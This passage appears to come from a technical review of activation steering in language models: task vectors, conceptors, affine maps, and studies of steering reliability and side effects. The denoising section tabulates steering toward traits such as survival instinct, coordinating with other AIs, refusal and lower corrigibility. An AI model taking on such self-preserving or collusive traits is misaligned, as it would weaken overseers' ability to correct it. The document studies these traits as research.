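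Specifying the procedure itself would take far more bits. If each antonym is one token from a vocabulary of 50,000, a table of antonyms for 1,000 words takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits per entry, or about 15,600 bits in total. That is over three times the information gain that Kuratov and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B. A vector with that capacity would hold only about 300 entries. A model's existing knowledge of antonyms could be used to compress the table, but then the weights would supply most of the procedure, as they seem to do for function vectors.

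A model may need very little information to improve at a task. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) improved the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B by training just 13 numbers, or 208 bits in total. The numbers set the strengths of small, partly random changes to the model's weights, so they didn't form a steering vector. The researchers trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers.

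Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. This probably overstates the improvement, since in another of their comparisons the untrained model scored 88.2% and the trained one 91.8%. The gain was clearer across six maths benchmarks, where the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. 208 bits can store only 26 characters of plain text, far too few to explain how to solve maths problems. The model must already have been able to use most of the necessary methods, and the training made it use them more reliably.

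In the same study, Morris and colleagues also trained models to imitate written solutions. Training 13 numbers this way raised accuracy on GSM8K to only 83%. They suggest that a model that learns by imitation has to absorb many details of the solutions that don't affect whether the answer is right. A reward for a correct answer contains at most one bit per attempt, but that bit indicates whether the answer is right. This hypothesis fits well with the distinction between specifying a solution's wording, which takes many bits, and selecting a better way of working, which takes few.

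*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) found that one fixed, trained steering vector recovered most of the improvement from reinforcement learning when added in the lower or middle layers, but much less when added near the output. As with sentence recovery in GPT-2, the vector needs later layers that can respond to it.

### When the model has nothing to select

Research on prompts describes the limits of selection more exactly. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal model that starts with many possible tasks and uses the prompt to work out which one it faces. A long enough prompt can narrow these to any single task covered in training. If a task requires behaviour unlike anything in training, researchers may have to change the weights.

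They tested this on small networks trained to predict coin flips, where each coin had its own probability of landing heads. They then trained a sequence of six input vectors, used as a prompt, to prepare a network for a new task. This worked perfectly for a coin with a 20% chance of heads, but it failed when the coin was equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. A prompt can provide evidence for 20% or for 80%, but it can't make the network certain that the probability is one of the two. Changing the weights can solve this problem.

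The network failed because it had no internal state that matched "20% or 80%, equally likely" and that an input could select. Lack of space wasn't the cause, since that description is very short. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a similar limit for transformers with one layer. Under its assumptions, no prompt of any length can make the network reproduce certain sets of just two input-output pairs. More capacity therefore isn't always enough, but the theorem doesn't cover deeper networks or vectors added to activations, so it can't establish a general limit on steering.

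There is also evidence that vectors can do more than select what a model learned in training. Genewein and colleagues found that trained input vectors could make even untrained transformers predict coin flips well, so random weights evidently contain some computations that the right input can use. Coin flips are very simple, however, and according to the theoretical work summarised in *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a new task must be fairly close to the model's training for the weights to contain the circuits to solve it.

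For steering vectors, the complexity of a concept matters less than whether the model has learned it. Inferring a program's types may take thousands of steps of computation, but if a model can already do it, a vector might need only a few bits to make it do so. The vectors for type prediction and antonyms therefore don't conflict with the limits on capacity. Their success is evidence as much about the model as about the vectors, because adding the same vectors to a model that hadn't learned these procedures would do nothing useful.

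Difference in means can't extract a concept the model has never learned. If we sort sentences by a rule the model can't compute, such as a random label, the difference between the two average activations will shrink towards zero as the number of examples grows. If the labels correlate with something the model does represent, such as sentence length, the vector will capture that instead.

A trained vector can also supply information that wasn't in the model, but whether it can add a new concept this way depends on the concept. An invented function that gives a word's antonym and then capitalises it can be described briefly in terms of functions the model already knows, so a vector might be able to make the model combine them. A secret code that replaces each of 1,000 words with another chosen at random can't be shortened like this, because the model has no knowledge that would help to compress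 it. The code takes as many bits as the table of antonyms, which is more than one vector in Llama-3.1-8B could hold, even if the model could use all of the vector's capacity.

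## What one fixed vector cannot express

Even a vector that can hold thousands of bits is limited, because the researcher adds the same numbers for every input. Suppose a model has to switch the case of letters, writing "A" after "a" and "b" after "B". A vector that makes capital letters more likely helps with "a" but hurts with "B", and one that makes lowercase letters more likely does the reverse.

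The same addition can still have different effects on different inputs. If F stands for everything the model computes after the point of addition, the vector v changes the output by

F(h + v) − F(h)

Adding v to h changes the logits by Uv for every input if only the final multiplication by U remains. The change can vary with h if many layers remain, because those layers are not linear. How much one vector can express therefore depends on the layers after it.

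### A task vector as one blended example

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a task vector acts like a single example in the prompt, which the model makes by blending the real examples. The paper derives this from a simplified transformer with no MLPs and without the usual nonlinear step in its attention heads. The network receives pairs of vectors (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where y = Wx for some hidden matrix W, and has to predict the output for a new input q.

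One attention layer of this kind can make the prediction

ŷ ∝ y₁(x₁·q) + y₂(x₂·q) + … + yₙ(xₙ·q)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each example contributes its own output, weighted by how similar its input is to the query.

Dong and colleagues then put an arrow between each input and its output, as in "hot → cold". They prove that the training loss has stationary points at which the network collects a weighted sum of the inputs, x̄, and a weighted sum of the outputs, ȳ, at the arrow. The networks they trained came close to this structure. The activation at the last arrow is the task vector, and inserting it into a prompt without examples gives the prediction

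ŷ ∝ ȳ(x̄·q)

In the letter task, let "a" be (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1), and suppose the prompt contains the examples a → A and A → a. With the examples kept separate, the query "a" gives (0, 1), which is "A", and the query "A" gives "a". Blending them into one input x̄ and one output ȳ leaves the network no better than chance, whether the weights are equal or unequal. With equal weights, x̄ and ȳ are both (0.5, 0.5), and the query "a" gives (0.25, 0.25), which is equally close to both letters. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, x̄ is (0.8, 0.2) and ȳ is (0.2, 0.8), so both queries give "A", which is correct only for the query "a".

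In their trained networks, the task vector performed about as well as one real example. They also traced how information moves through a large language model and found that information from all the examples' outputs reaches the last arrow just before the layer where inserting the task vector works best.

### The rank-one argument

With a task vector, the prediction in this simplified network is always a multiple of ȳ, whatever the query. The matrix that produces it has rank one, which means that all its outputs lie along a single line. Dong and colleagues prove that no rank-one matrix W can turn x into y and also turn y back into x, unless y = x or y = −x. The proof is short:

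1. Any rank-one matrix has the form Wz = a(b·z) for two fixed vectors a and b, so its outputs are all multiples of a.
2. If y = Wx and x = Wy, then x and y are both multiples of a. Neither is zero, so y = cx for some number c.
3. Therefore Wx = cx, and x = Wy = cWx = c²x.
4. So c² = 1, which leaves only c = 1 and c = −1.

A rank-one matrix is slightly more flexible than adding a fixed vector, which Todd and colleagues ruled out for antonyms, because it also allows y = −x.

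### Tasks that run in both directions

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B. They mixed a task and its reverse in one prompt, such as English-to-French and French-to-English translation. The query determines the direction, so each query still has one correct answer. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, then the accuracy with the task vector.

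| Task | Forwards | Backwards | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and capital letters | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| English and Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
| go and going | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| go and went | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
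| go and gone | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.33 |
| dog and dogs | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |

The result for letters is the clearest. The model switches case perfectly when it has examples, but does little better than chance with the task vector. Dong and colleagues report that with the vector it usually produced the right letter but in an unpredictable case, much as in the toy calculation.

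Some of the other rows are weaker evidence because the two-way task was hard even with examples. Llama-7B scored only 54% for English and French and 52% for "go" and "went". But difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect. In 15 of the 16 one-way tests, the task vector kept at least 84% of the accuracy that the examples gave, compared with 51% to 67% in the eight two-way tests.

The two exceptions were copying a letter, where the task vector reached 0.98 compared with 1.00 for examples, and antonyms, where it scored at most ten percentage points lower than examples. Dong and colleagues match these to the two cases their proof allows, with copying as y = x and antonyms as y = −x.

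### Whether rank explains the failure

The rank-one argument doesn't explain what happens in Llama-7B, because it would also rule out a one-way task on which the task vector usually succeeds. A rank-one matrix couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" unless "A" and "B" lay along the same line, yet the task vector was right 91% of the time. The layers after the vector must be supplying the right letter. That means they do more than multiply by a rank-one matrix, so the proof doesn't show that two-way tasks are impossible.

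The exceptions don't fit the argument well either. The proof considers one pair of words at a time, but a task vector has to work for every pair. To copy all 26 letters, a matrix must leave 26 vectors unchanged, and a rank-one matrix can do this only for vectors along one line. The same limit applies to reversing the signs of the vectors for "happy", "big" and "old" at once. Antonyms are also probably not negatives of each other. "Hot" and "cold" are both adjectives about temperature and occur in similar sentences, so their vectors probably have much in common.

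A simpler explanation keeps the idea of a blended example but drops the claim about rank. On this view, a task vector fails when a single example would leave the rule ambiguous. The example "a → A" suggests the rule "write the capital", which is wrong for half of the queries. "Happy → sad" suggests "write the opposite", which is right in both directions, and "A → A" suggests copying.

Results from Llama-13B in the same study support this explanation. On two-way tasks, the task vector alone scored 51%, between the scores for one real example (45%) and two (56%). On one-way grammatical tasks, such as forming plurals, it scored 85%, slightly above the score for three real examples. So the vector was worth fewer examples when the task had two directions. Testing symmetrical relations unrelated to opposites, such as naming the other member of a famous duo, would be a good way to separate the two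 explanations. If the task vector turned "Laurel" into "Hardy" and "Hardy" into "Laurel", negation could not explain the result.

In a nonlinear network, a fixed vector can in principle carry out a two-way task. Suppose that e is 1 for an English word and 0 otherwise, f is 1 for a French word and 0 otherwise, and s is normally 0. Two units in a later layer compute

max(0, e + s − 1) and max(0, f + s − 1)

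The first unit starts a translation into French, and the second starts a translation into English. Without steering, both units are 0. If a researcher adds a vector that raises s to 1, an English word activates only the first unit and a French word only the second. The limit that Dong and colleagues found is therefore probably due to what Llama stores at the last arrow, rather than to what any fixed vector could do.

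If one blended example is too few, several should help. Dong and colleagues inserted a different task vector at every arrow in a prompt that also contained real examples. On two-way tasks with one example in the prompt, Llama-13B's accuracy rose from 60.4% with a single vector to 61.8% with multiple vectors. With four examples, it rose from 70.4% to 72.5%. These gains are small, and on translation and grammar the extra vectors often made the results slightly worse. Since each additional vector should have raised the rank, these results do little to support the view that rank was the obstacle.

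### Features with more than one dimension

A fixed vector is also a poor match for a concept whose values don't lie along a line. The standard example is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, as Engels and colleagues reported in 2024.

If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78). Moving from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78). Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), and adding the same vector to it gives (−1.28, 1.21), which lies outside the circle and is still closer to Thursday than to any other day. No other vector would work for the whole week either. If adding v turned each day into the next, seven additions would lead back to the start, so 7v = 0 and v would be zero.

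Moving from one day to the next on the circle requires a rotation, which is a matrix of rank two. A fixed vector can't perform that rotation, but it can push a model towards one particular day or trigger a procedure for "the next day" in later layers. The function vector that continued "Sunday" with "Monday" presumably does the latter.

Bürger and colleagues argue that truth occupies two directions. If they are right, truth poses a milder version of the same problem, because moving a statement's representation from false to true takes a different shift for negated sentences than for affirmative ones.

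### Letting the shift depend on the input

The natural remedy is to make the shift depend on the activation. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2026) measured how much this helps. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same queries with and without 30 examples in the prompt, and recorded the difference in the last layer's activations. They then tried three ways to reproduce this difference in a prompt without examples: adding its average over 256 queries, predicting it from the activation with a matrix, and predicting it from the activation with a small neural network. The table gives the average accuracy on eight classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic and reviews by sentiment.

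| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 63.5 |
| Constant shift | 55.7 |
| Shift from a matrix, Wh | 75.2 |
| Shift from a two-layer network | 77.7 |
| 30 examples in the prompt | 82.7 |

The constant shift made the model perform worse than it did with no help, while the matrix recovered more than half of the benefit of the examples. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the shift has to depend on the query.

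A constant vector added after the last layer raises or lowers each label's score by the same amount for every query. When there are only two labels, such as "positive" and "negative", it moves the threshold between them but can't change which of two reviews looks more positive. This limit doesn't necessarily apply at earlier layers. Task vectors made with Hendel and colleagues' method and inserted at an earlier layer reached 70.8% on the same eight tasks. The matrix beat these vectors by about 5 points and the constant vector by nearly 20, so most of the larger gap seems to come from the choice of layer.

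The matrix also transferred poorly between positions. When Kwon and colleagues fitted a matrix on the first token of the answer to GSM8K maths problems and applied it at every token, accuracy fell from 22% to under 2%. Fitting the matrix on all positions raised accuracy to 29%, still far below the 50% the model reached with examples.

None of the methods did well when the function was new. In one test, the model saw lists of six random numbers, each with an output that was a weighted sum of the six, and had to infer the weights. Always answering 0 would give an average squared error of about 6. The error was 5.97 with the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues, 5.23 with function vectors and 5.13 with the matrix, compared with 3.97 for 30 examples in the prompt. Dong and colleagues analysed a similar problem in their simplified network. In a real model, even the matrix, which makes the shift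 depend on the input, recovered little of the function.

### Conceptors and affine maps

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* replaces addition with multiplication. Instead of averaging the activations from prompts that demonstrate a task, it computes

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where R is the average of the products hhᵀ over those activations and a is a number called the aperture. The steered activation is Ch, times a strength that the researcher chooses. The matrix C, the conceptor, keeps the directions in which the task's activations are large and shrinks the others. A direction in which the average squared activation is λ keeps the fraction λ/(λ + a⁻²). With a = 0.1, the value that worked best, a direction with λ = 900 keeps 90% of its size, and one with λ = 1 keeps about 1%.

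The table shows GPT-J's accuracy (%) on single-word tasks without examples in the prompt. Mean-centring subtracts an average activation from the vector before the vector is added, so it contains less of what many prompts share.

| Task | Addition | Addition, mean-centred | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 20.5 | 31.2 | 52.1 |
| Capitalise | 93.2 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| Country to capital | 32.0 | 63.9 | 81.6 |
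| English to French | 18.9 | 34.3 | 59.0 |
| Past tense | 69.7 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

Conceptors beat addition on every task, and by a wide margin on antonyms and French. But the added vector was a plain average of whole activations, which is a weak form of steering vector. Function vectors are also fixed vectors, and in the same model they reached 48% on antonyms and 83% on capitals. The two studies set steering strength differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better choice of vector can recover much of the conceptor's gain on these two tasks. On French, the function vector reached 45%, still well below the conceptor.

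It is also possible to combine two conceptors with an operation that works like a logical AND:

C₁ ∧ C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

If one conceptor keeps 90% of a direction and the other keeps 10%, the combination keeps just under 10%, so it keeps only directions that matter to both tasks. On three compound functions, combining conceptors worked better than averaging the two steering vectors. For antonyms and French, it even beat a steering vector computed from examples of the compound task.

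Addition and conceptors are both special cases of an affine map, which has the form

h′ = Wh + b

Addition leaves W as the identity matrix, and a conceptor leaves b at zero. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues studied steering with such maps in *Representation Surgery* (2024). The extra freedom matters when two groups of activations differ in their spread as well as their average. For a single number, with averages μ₊ and μ₋ and standard deviations s₊ and s₋, the map

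h′ = μ₊ + (s₊/s₋)(h − μ₋)

gives the second group the average and the spread of the first. In the earlier example with true statements at −1 and 1 and false ones at −3 and 3, where the difference in means was zero, the affine map divides by 3 and moves the false statements exactly onto the true ones.

The drawback of a matrix is its size. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a matrix has nearly 17 million entries and a vector has 4,096, so the matrix could store far more about a particular task and its data. When a matrix succeeds where a vector fails, the model may represent the concept in a way that adding a vector can't capture, or the matrix may itself have learned part of the task.

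### Fixed vectors and gates in reasoning models

Fixed vectors do surprisingly well at mathematical reasoning, even though it seems to require more of a vector than switching the case of letters. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained a copy of each model by reinforcement learning on maths, science, code or instruction-following. They then trained steering vectors to make the original model's predictions match those of the improved copy. They usually used one vector at each of 16 layers and kept it the same for every input and token. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the vectors contained 40,960 numbers in total, equal to about 0.001% of the number of weights.

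These vectors recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks. They did much worse when the teacher wasn't produced by reinforcement learning on the original model. The larger the difference between teacher and student, the more the necessary correction seems to depend on the input.

An experiment with gates shows why fixed vectors work badly near the output. A gate lets the strength of the vector vary from token to token:

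h′ = h + g(a·h)b

Here b is the steering vector, a is a second trained vector, and g turns the dot product a·h into a number between 0 and 1. When g is close to 0 at a token, the steering vector has almost no effect there. Adding this gate improved the results at all four late layers tested. To control for the extra parameters, the researchers also trained a version with the same number of parameters but a constant strength, and it didn't produce the improvement. In the late layers, the gate values were mostly near 0 or near 1, so the vector was switched on for some tokens and off for others. In earlier layers, they were spread across the whole range.

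When a steering vector is added near the output, few layers remain that can make its effect differ between tokens, so the intervention itself has to vary from token to token.

The success of these vectors is weaker evidence that the researchers found the direction the model uses. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they trained eight sets of vectors, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones at every layer. The first set reached 67.5% on science questions and the eighth still reached 62.0%. Apparently, many different directions can produce similar behaviour, at least when researchers train them for it. The vectors also lay mostly outside the directions in which ordinary activations vary most. On four science topics, they had only 1–2% of their squared length in the top tenth of these directions, where random vectors would have 10%.

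### Tasks that need more than one position

Everything so far assumes that the information about a task is in one place. Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this assumption in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), using Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Following Hendel and colleagues, they extracted task vectors at the final colon before the answer and inserted them into prompts without examples.

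For 12 of 14 simple tasks, the vectors improved as the prompt contained more examples. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. With 32 examples in the prompt, the models had become much better at counting, but the task vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. Counting requires the model to keep a running total, and the researchers suggest that the model may not condense this process into one activation. Or it may do so, but inserting the activation isn't enough to restart the process.

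Longer answers show the limit more directly. Some prompts asked for a different operation on each of several words, such as giving the antonym of the first. The vector from the colon carried only the first operation, so the model produced the first answer correctly and then stopped following the task. Vectors for the later operations appeared at the commas, just before the model needed them. However, inserting the vectors at the commas alone did not fully restore the later operations either, so Li and colleagues suggest that the complete representation is distributed over the colon and the commas. In some other long tasks, including ones that operate on a whole list, a single vector did support the complete answer.

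Probing alone would have been misleading here. Linear probes could identify which of the 14 tasks a prompt contained from almost any formatting token, including the "Q" at the start of each question, but inserting the activations from most of these tokens hardly helped the model do the task. Only a few positions held the task information in a form that could make the model perform the task.

For compound tasks, a researcher may need different vectors at different points in the answer, and has to know where one operation ends and the next begins. This is possible for a comma-separated list of three words, but would be much harder for ordinary text, where the operations overlap and their boundaries aren't marked. Li and colleagues mostly inserted one activation at one layer, so intervening at several layers might still restore tasks that their vectors could not.

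## Why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Suppose a steering vector raises the score of the wanted answer by 2 points on six questions out of ten and lowers it by 1 point on the other four. The average gain is 0.8 points, so the vector seems to work, even though it lowers the score on 40% of the questions. Early steering studies mostly reported such averages, and an average gain on TruthfulQA can hide the same problem.

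### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this variation in detail, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They took 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them written by a language model to test for a particular trait or opinion. One dataset tests for short-sightedness, for example by offering $10 now or $100 in a week. They used Panickssery and colleagues' method to make a vector for each dataset, in both Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

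For each question, they computed

m = score of the answer that shows the trait − score of the other answer

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. They call the slope of this line the steerability. If m is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5. A question with a negative slope is "anti-steerable", because the vector makes the wanted answer less likely. This doesn't always change the model's choice, since m could fall from 3 to 2.5 and leave the same answer ahead.

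Every dataset contained some anti-steerable questions, and in several nearly half the questions were anti-steerable. Part of the variation came from the labels on the answers. Tan and colleagues had labelled the answer showing the trait "A" as often as "B", but the model could still be easier to push towards one letter than the other. Steering worked better when the wanted answer was "B" in a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was "A" in one about self-awareness. Labels explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

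Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The vectors also transferred fairly well to prompts with an added instruction to show or avoid the trait, though their effect was weaker on average. They tended to transfer less well when the instruction alone changed the model's behaviour a lot. This correlation was weak, but it points to a problem, because people usually want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

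### Agreement among the differences

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the activations that predict these failures. He used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of these trait datasets, making each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other questions. For each test question, he measured how much m changed when he added the vector at layer 13 with a strength of 1. Across all datasets, m moved the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of test questions, depending on the style of the extraction prompts. In individual datasets, the proportion ranged from 3% to 50%.

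One predictor was how well the individual differences agree. With dᵢ for the activation difference of each pair and v for their average, the steering vector, Braun measured agreement by the average cosine similarity

(1/n) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, v)

The table shows two sets of three differences.

| Differences | Average | Cosine similarity of each with the average |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (0.9, 0) | (0.97, 0) | 0.995, 0.995, 1 |
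| (1, 0), (−0.8, 0.6), (0.1, −1) | (0.10, −0.13) | 0.60, −0.96, 0.86 |

In the first set, the average is a good substitute for each of the differences. In the second set, the differences mostly cancel out, so the average is only a sixth as long as a typical difference and represents none of them well. It also points almost directly away from (−0.8, 0.6), so adding it will make things worse if a new question needs a shift like that one.

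Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. In the most steerable datasets, the differences were about twice as long as their average, and in the least steerable they were more than four times as long. These ratios indicate roughly how high the agreement was. The part of each difference that lies along v averages exactly to the length of v, so if the differences have similar lengths, the agreement is about

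length of v / average length of the differences

That gives about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. So even where steering works best, a typical difference is about 60° from the vector.

### Separation of the two classes

The other predictor was how far apart the two classes lie along the steering vector. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two class averages and computed

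d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋)/2)

Suppose the two classes have averages of 1 and −1 on the line. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and, for bell-shaped distributions, about 2% of activations fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% fall on the wrong side. An activation's position on the line is then a poor guide to whether the model is about to show the trait, so moving it along the line is less likely to have the right effect. Higher d′ values were associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

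Researchers can compute both predictors before steering, so the predictors are useful as a warning. But the evidence is correlational, as Braun acknowledges, and comes from one model and one question format.

There are also two reasons to doubt that disagreement among the differences causes steering to fail. The first is that the answer letters also affect the differences. If c is the part of a difference due to the trait and l is the part due to the letter, half of the differences are c + l and half are c − l. When l is perpendicular to c and 1.7 times as long, every difference has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the mean difference, even though the trait contributes the same vector each time. Low agreement may therefore partly reflect that the trait's effect is small compared with the letter's, rather than that its direction varies.

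The second reason is that Braun raised the agreement without making steering more reliable. He tried seven styles of extraction prompt, including some that told the model to show or avoid the trait and ended before the answer. With these, vectors from just ten pairs were nearly the same as vectors from the full data, so the differences must have agreed closely. Yet no style was clearly better at steering. The instructions probably added the same component to every difference, whether or not it affected how the model would answer a question without instructions. (The test questions all had the format of the original extraction prompts, which may have favoured vectors made from those.)

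### Noise in vectors for complex concepts

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that steering vectors fail on some inputs because of noise in the training examples. It claims that complex concepts such as truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal are especially sensitive to this noise. This is plausible because it is easier to write two sentences that differ only in language than two answers that differ only in sycophancy.

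Their remedy uses a sparse autoencoder to break each activation down into learned directions wⱼ, each multiplied by a number aⱼ. The difference in means is then

v = Δa₁w₁ + Δa₂w₂ + … + Δε

where Δaⱼ is the difference between the two classes in the average of aⱼ, and Δε comes from whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Zhao and colleagues keep the k terms with the largest differences and drop the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B they tried values of k from 1,000 to 10,000, out of 131,072 directions.

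The success rate in the table is the increase in the percentage of outputs that show the wanted behaviour.

| Concept | Difference in means | Denoised, k = 1,000 | Denoised, best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 38 | 46 | 46 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| Short-sightedness | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Accepting correction | 14 | 18 | 18 |

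The gains from denoising are less certain than they look. Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so the improvement on sycophancy from 16% to 26% amounts to five more successes. The last column also shows results for the best of four values of k, chosen separately for each concept. With the same k for all six concepts, the average success rate was between 19.0% and 23.3%, compared with 19.7% without denoising.

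Zhao and colleagues didn't test truthfulness and had no simple concepts for comparison, so the claim that complex concepts suffer more remains untested. Success generally fell when they amplified the discarded terms, which suggests that those terms are unhelpful in large amounts.

The method can remove many small, accidental differences between the classes, but it can't remove a large one unrelated to the concept. If all the sycophantic answers were longer, the directions for length would differ strongly and survive the selection. Random noise shrinks as the number of pairs grows. In most of Braun's datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500, so random noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures he measured.

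### AxBench

Reliability matters less if another method does the same job better. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning for 500 concepts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model mention or express a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while following an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave each response a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

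3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a response with a zero on any of the three gets 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the overall score on the other half.

They also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text. The table gives the averages over two layers in each of the two models.

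| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (small trained changes to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (small trained changes to weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was the best way to control the model, and its lead grew with model size. In the smaller model it scored about 0.7, compared with 0.63 for ReFT-r1 at the earlier layer. In the larger model it scored 1.07, while ReFT-r1 did not improve. The difference in means and the probe detected concepts about as well as any method, but steered badly. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that accurate prediction does not guarantee good steering.

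The difference in means may have scored low partly because of the data. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contained a concept, and Gemma wrote the ones that didn't, so the vector also included any consistent difference between the two models' writing. AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues say tend to concern particular tokens rather than high-level abstractions. Its results are therefore better evidence about steering towards topics and words than about truth or functions.

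In a later paper, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders did badly because their features had the wrong labels. They labelled features by matching them with the tags that users had put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept only the 50 best matches among features that seemed likely to affect the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but fell short of prompting.

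This selection makes the comparison generous, because AxBench's methods had to steer towards every concept on its list. Jørgensen and Hansen separately argue that prompting has an unfair advantage, since companies train these models to follow instructions. That matters for studying what a vector can represent, but not for someone who only wants a model to talk about a topic such as baseball.

### Side effects

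A vector that reliably produces the desired behaviour can still harm the rest of the answer. In AxBench, stronger steering always made responses follow the instruction less well, whatever the steering method. In earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell as the strength increased. Moderate steering can do little damage to general knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering at strengths of 1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU's exam questions by only a couple of percentage points.

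A steering vector is likely to affect other behaviours whenever it isn't perpendicular to their directions. If a shift of length 10 has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the direction for refusal, it also moves the activation by 2 along that direction. The side effect may be welcome, as when Panickssery and colleagues subtracted a sycophancy vector and TruthfulQA scores rose slightly. But doubling the vector's strength doubles both the intended shift and the unwanted one, so adjusting the strength can't separate the two behaviours. Braun describes measuring how various vectors change the features of a sparse autoencoder, then designing a new vector to activate one feature and disturb the others as little as possible.

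### No single direction, or the wrong one

These failures may occur because the model has no single direction for the concept, in which case no fixed vector would work on every input, or because it has one that the difference in means didn't recover. Tan and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and add that one label may cover several behaviours that the model represents separately. "Sycophancy", for example, could include both praising a bad poem and agreeing with a user's politics.

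Braun favours the view that a single direction is too simple for the less steerable traits. His best evidence is that the same datasets tended to be hard to steer with all seven prompt styles, even though the vectors could be very different, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. But every vector was a difference in means from the same layer and the same underlying questions, so a weakness of the method could also explain the pattern. The individual questions that responded well often varied with the prompt style, so at least some questions that resisted one vector responded to another.

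Braun's probes completely separated the two classes even in a dataset that was hard to steer, but this is weak evidence that a usable direction exists. He tested the probes on the same 1,000 activations he had used to train them, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate 1,000 points almost regardless of their labels. Separation on new activations would be better evidence.

The difference in means also misses differences in spread, which Pham and colleagues tried to recover with a random projection. Their theorem guarantees extra information only when the difference in spread is large enough compared with the difference in means. Braun's results show little sign of such a difference for the traits he tested, since the two classes had similarly shaped distributions along the steering line. They could still differ in other directions.

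The best evidence that the method of finding the vector is at fault comes from AxBench. ReFT-r1 trains its vector, then adds it at test time as a fixed vector, just as difference in means does, but its average score was more than twice as high. So a better fixed vector existed for many of the concepts tested. Training alone doesn't guarantee a better one, because another trained vector in the comparison scored only 0.026.

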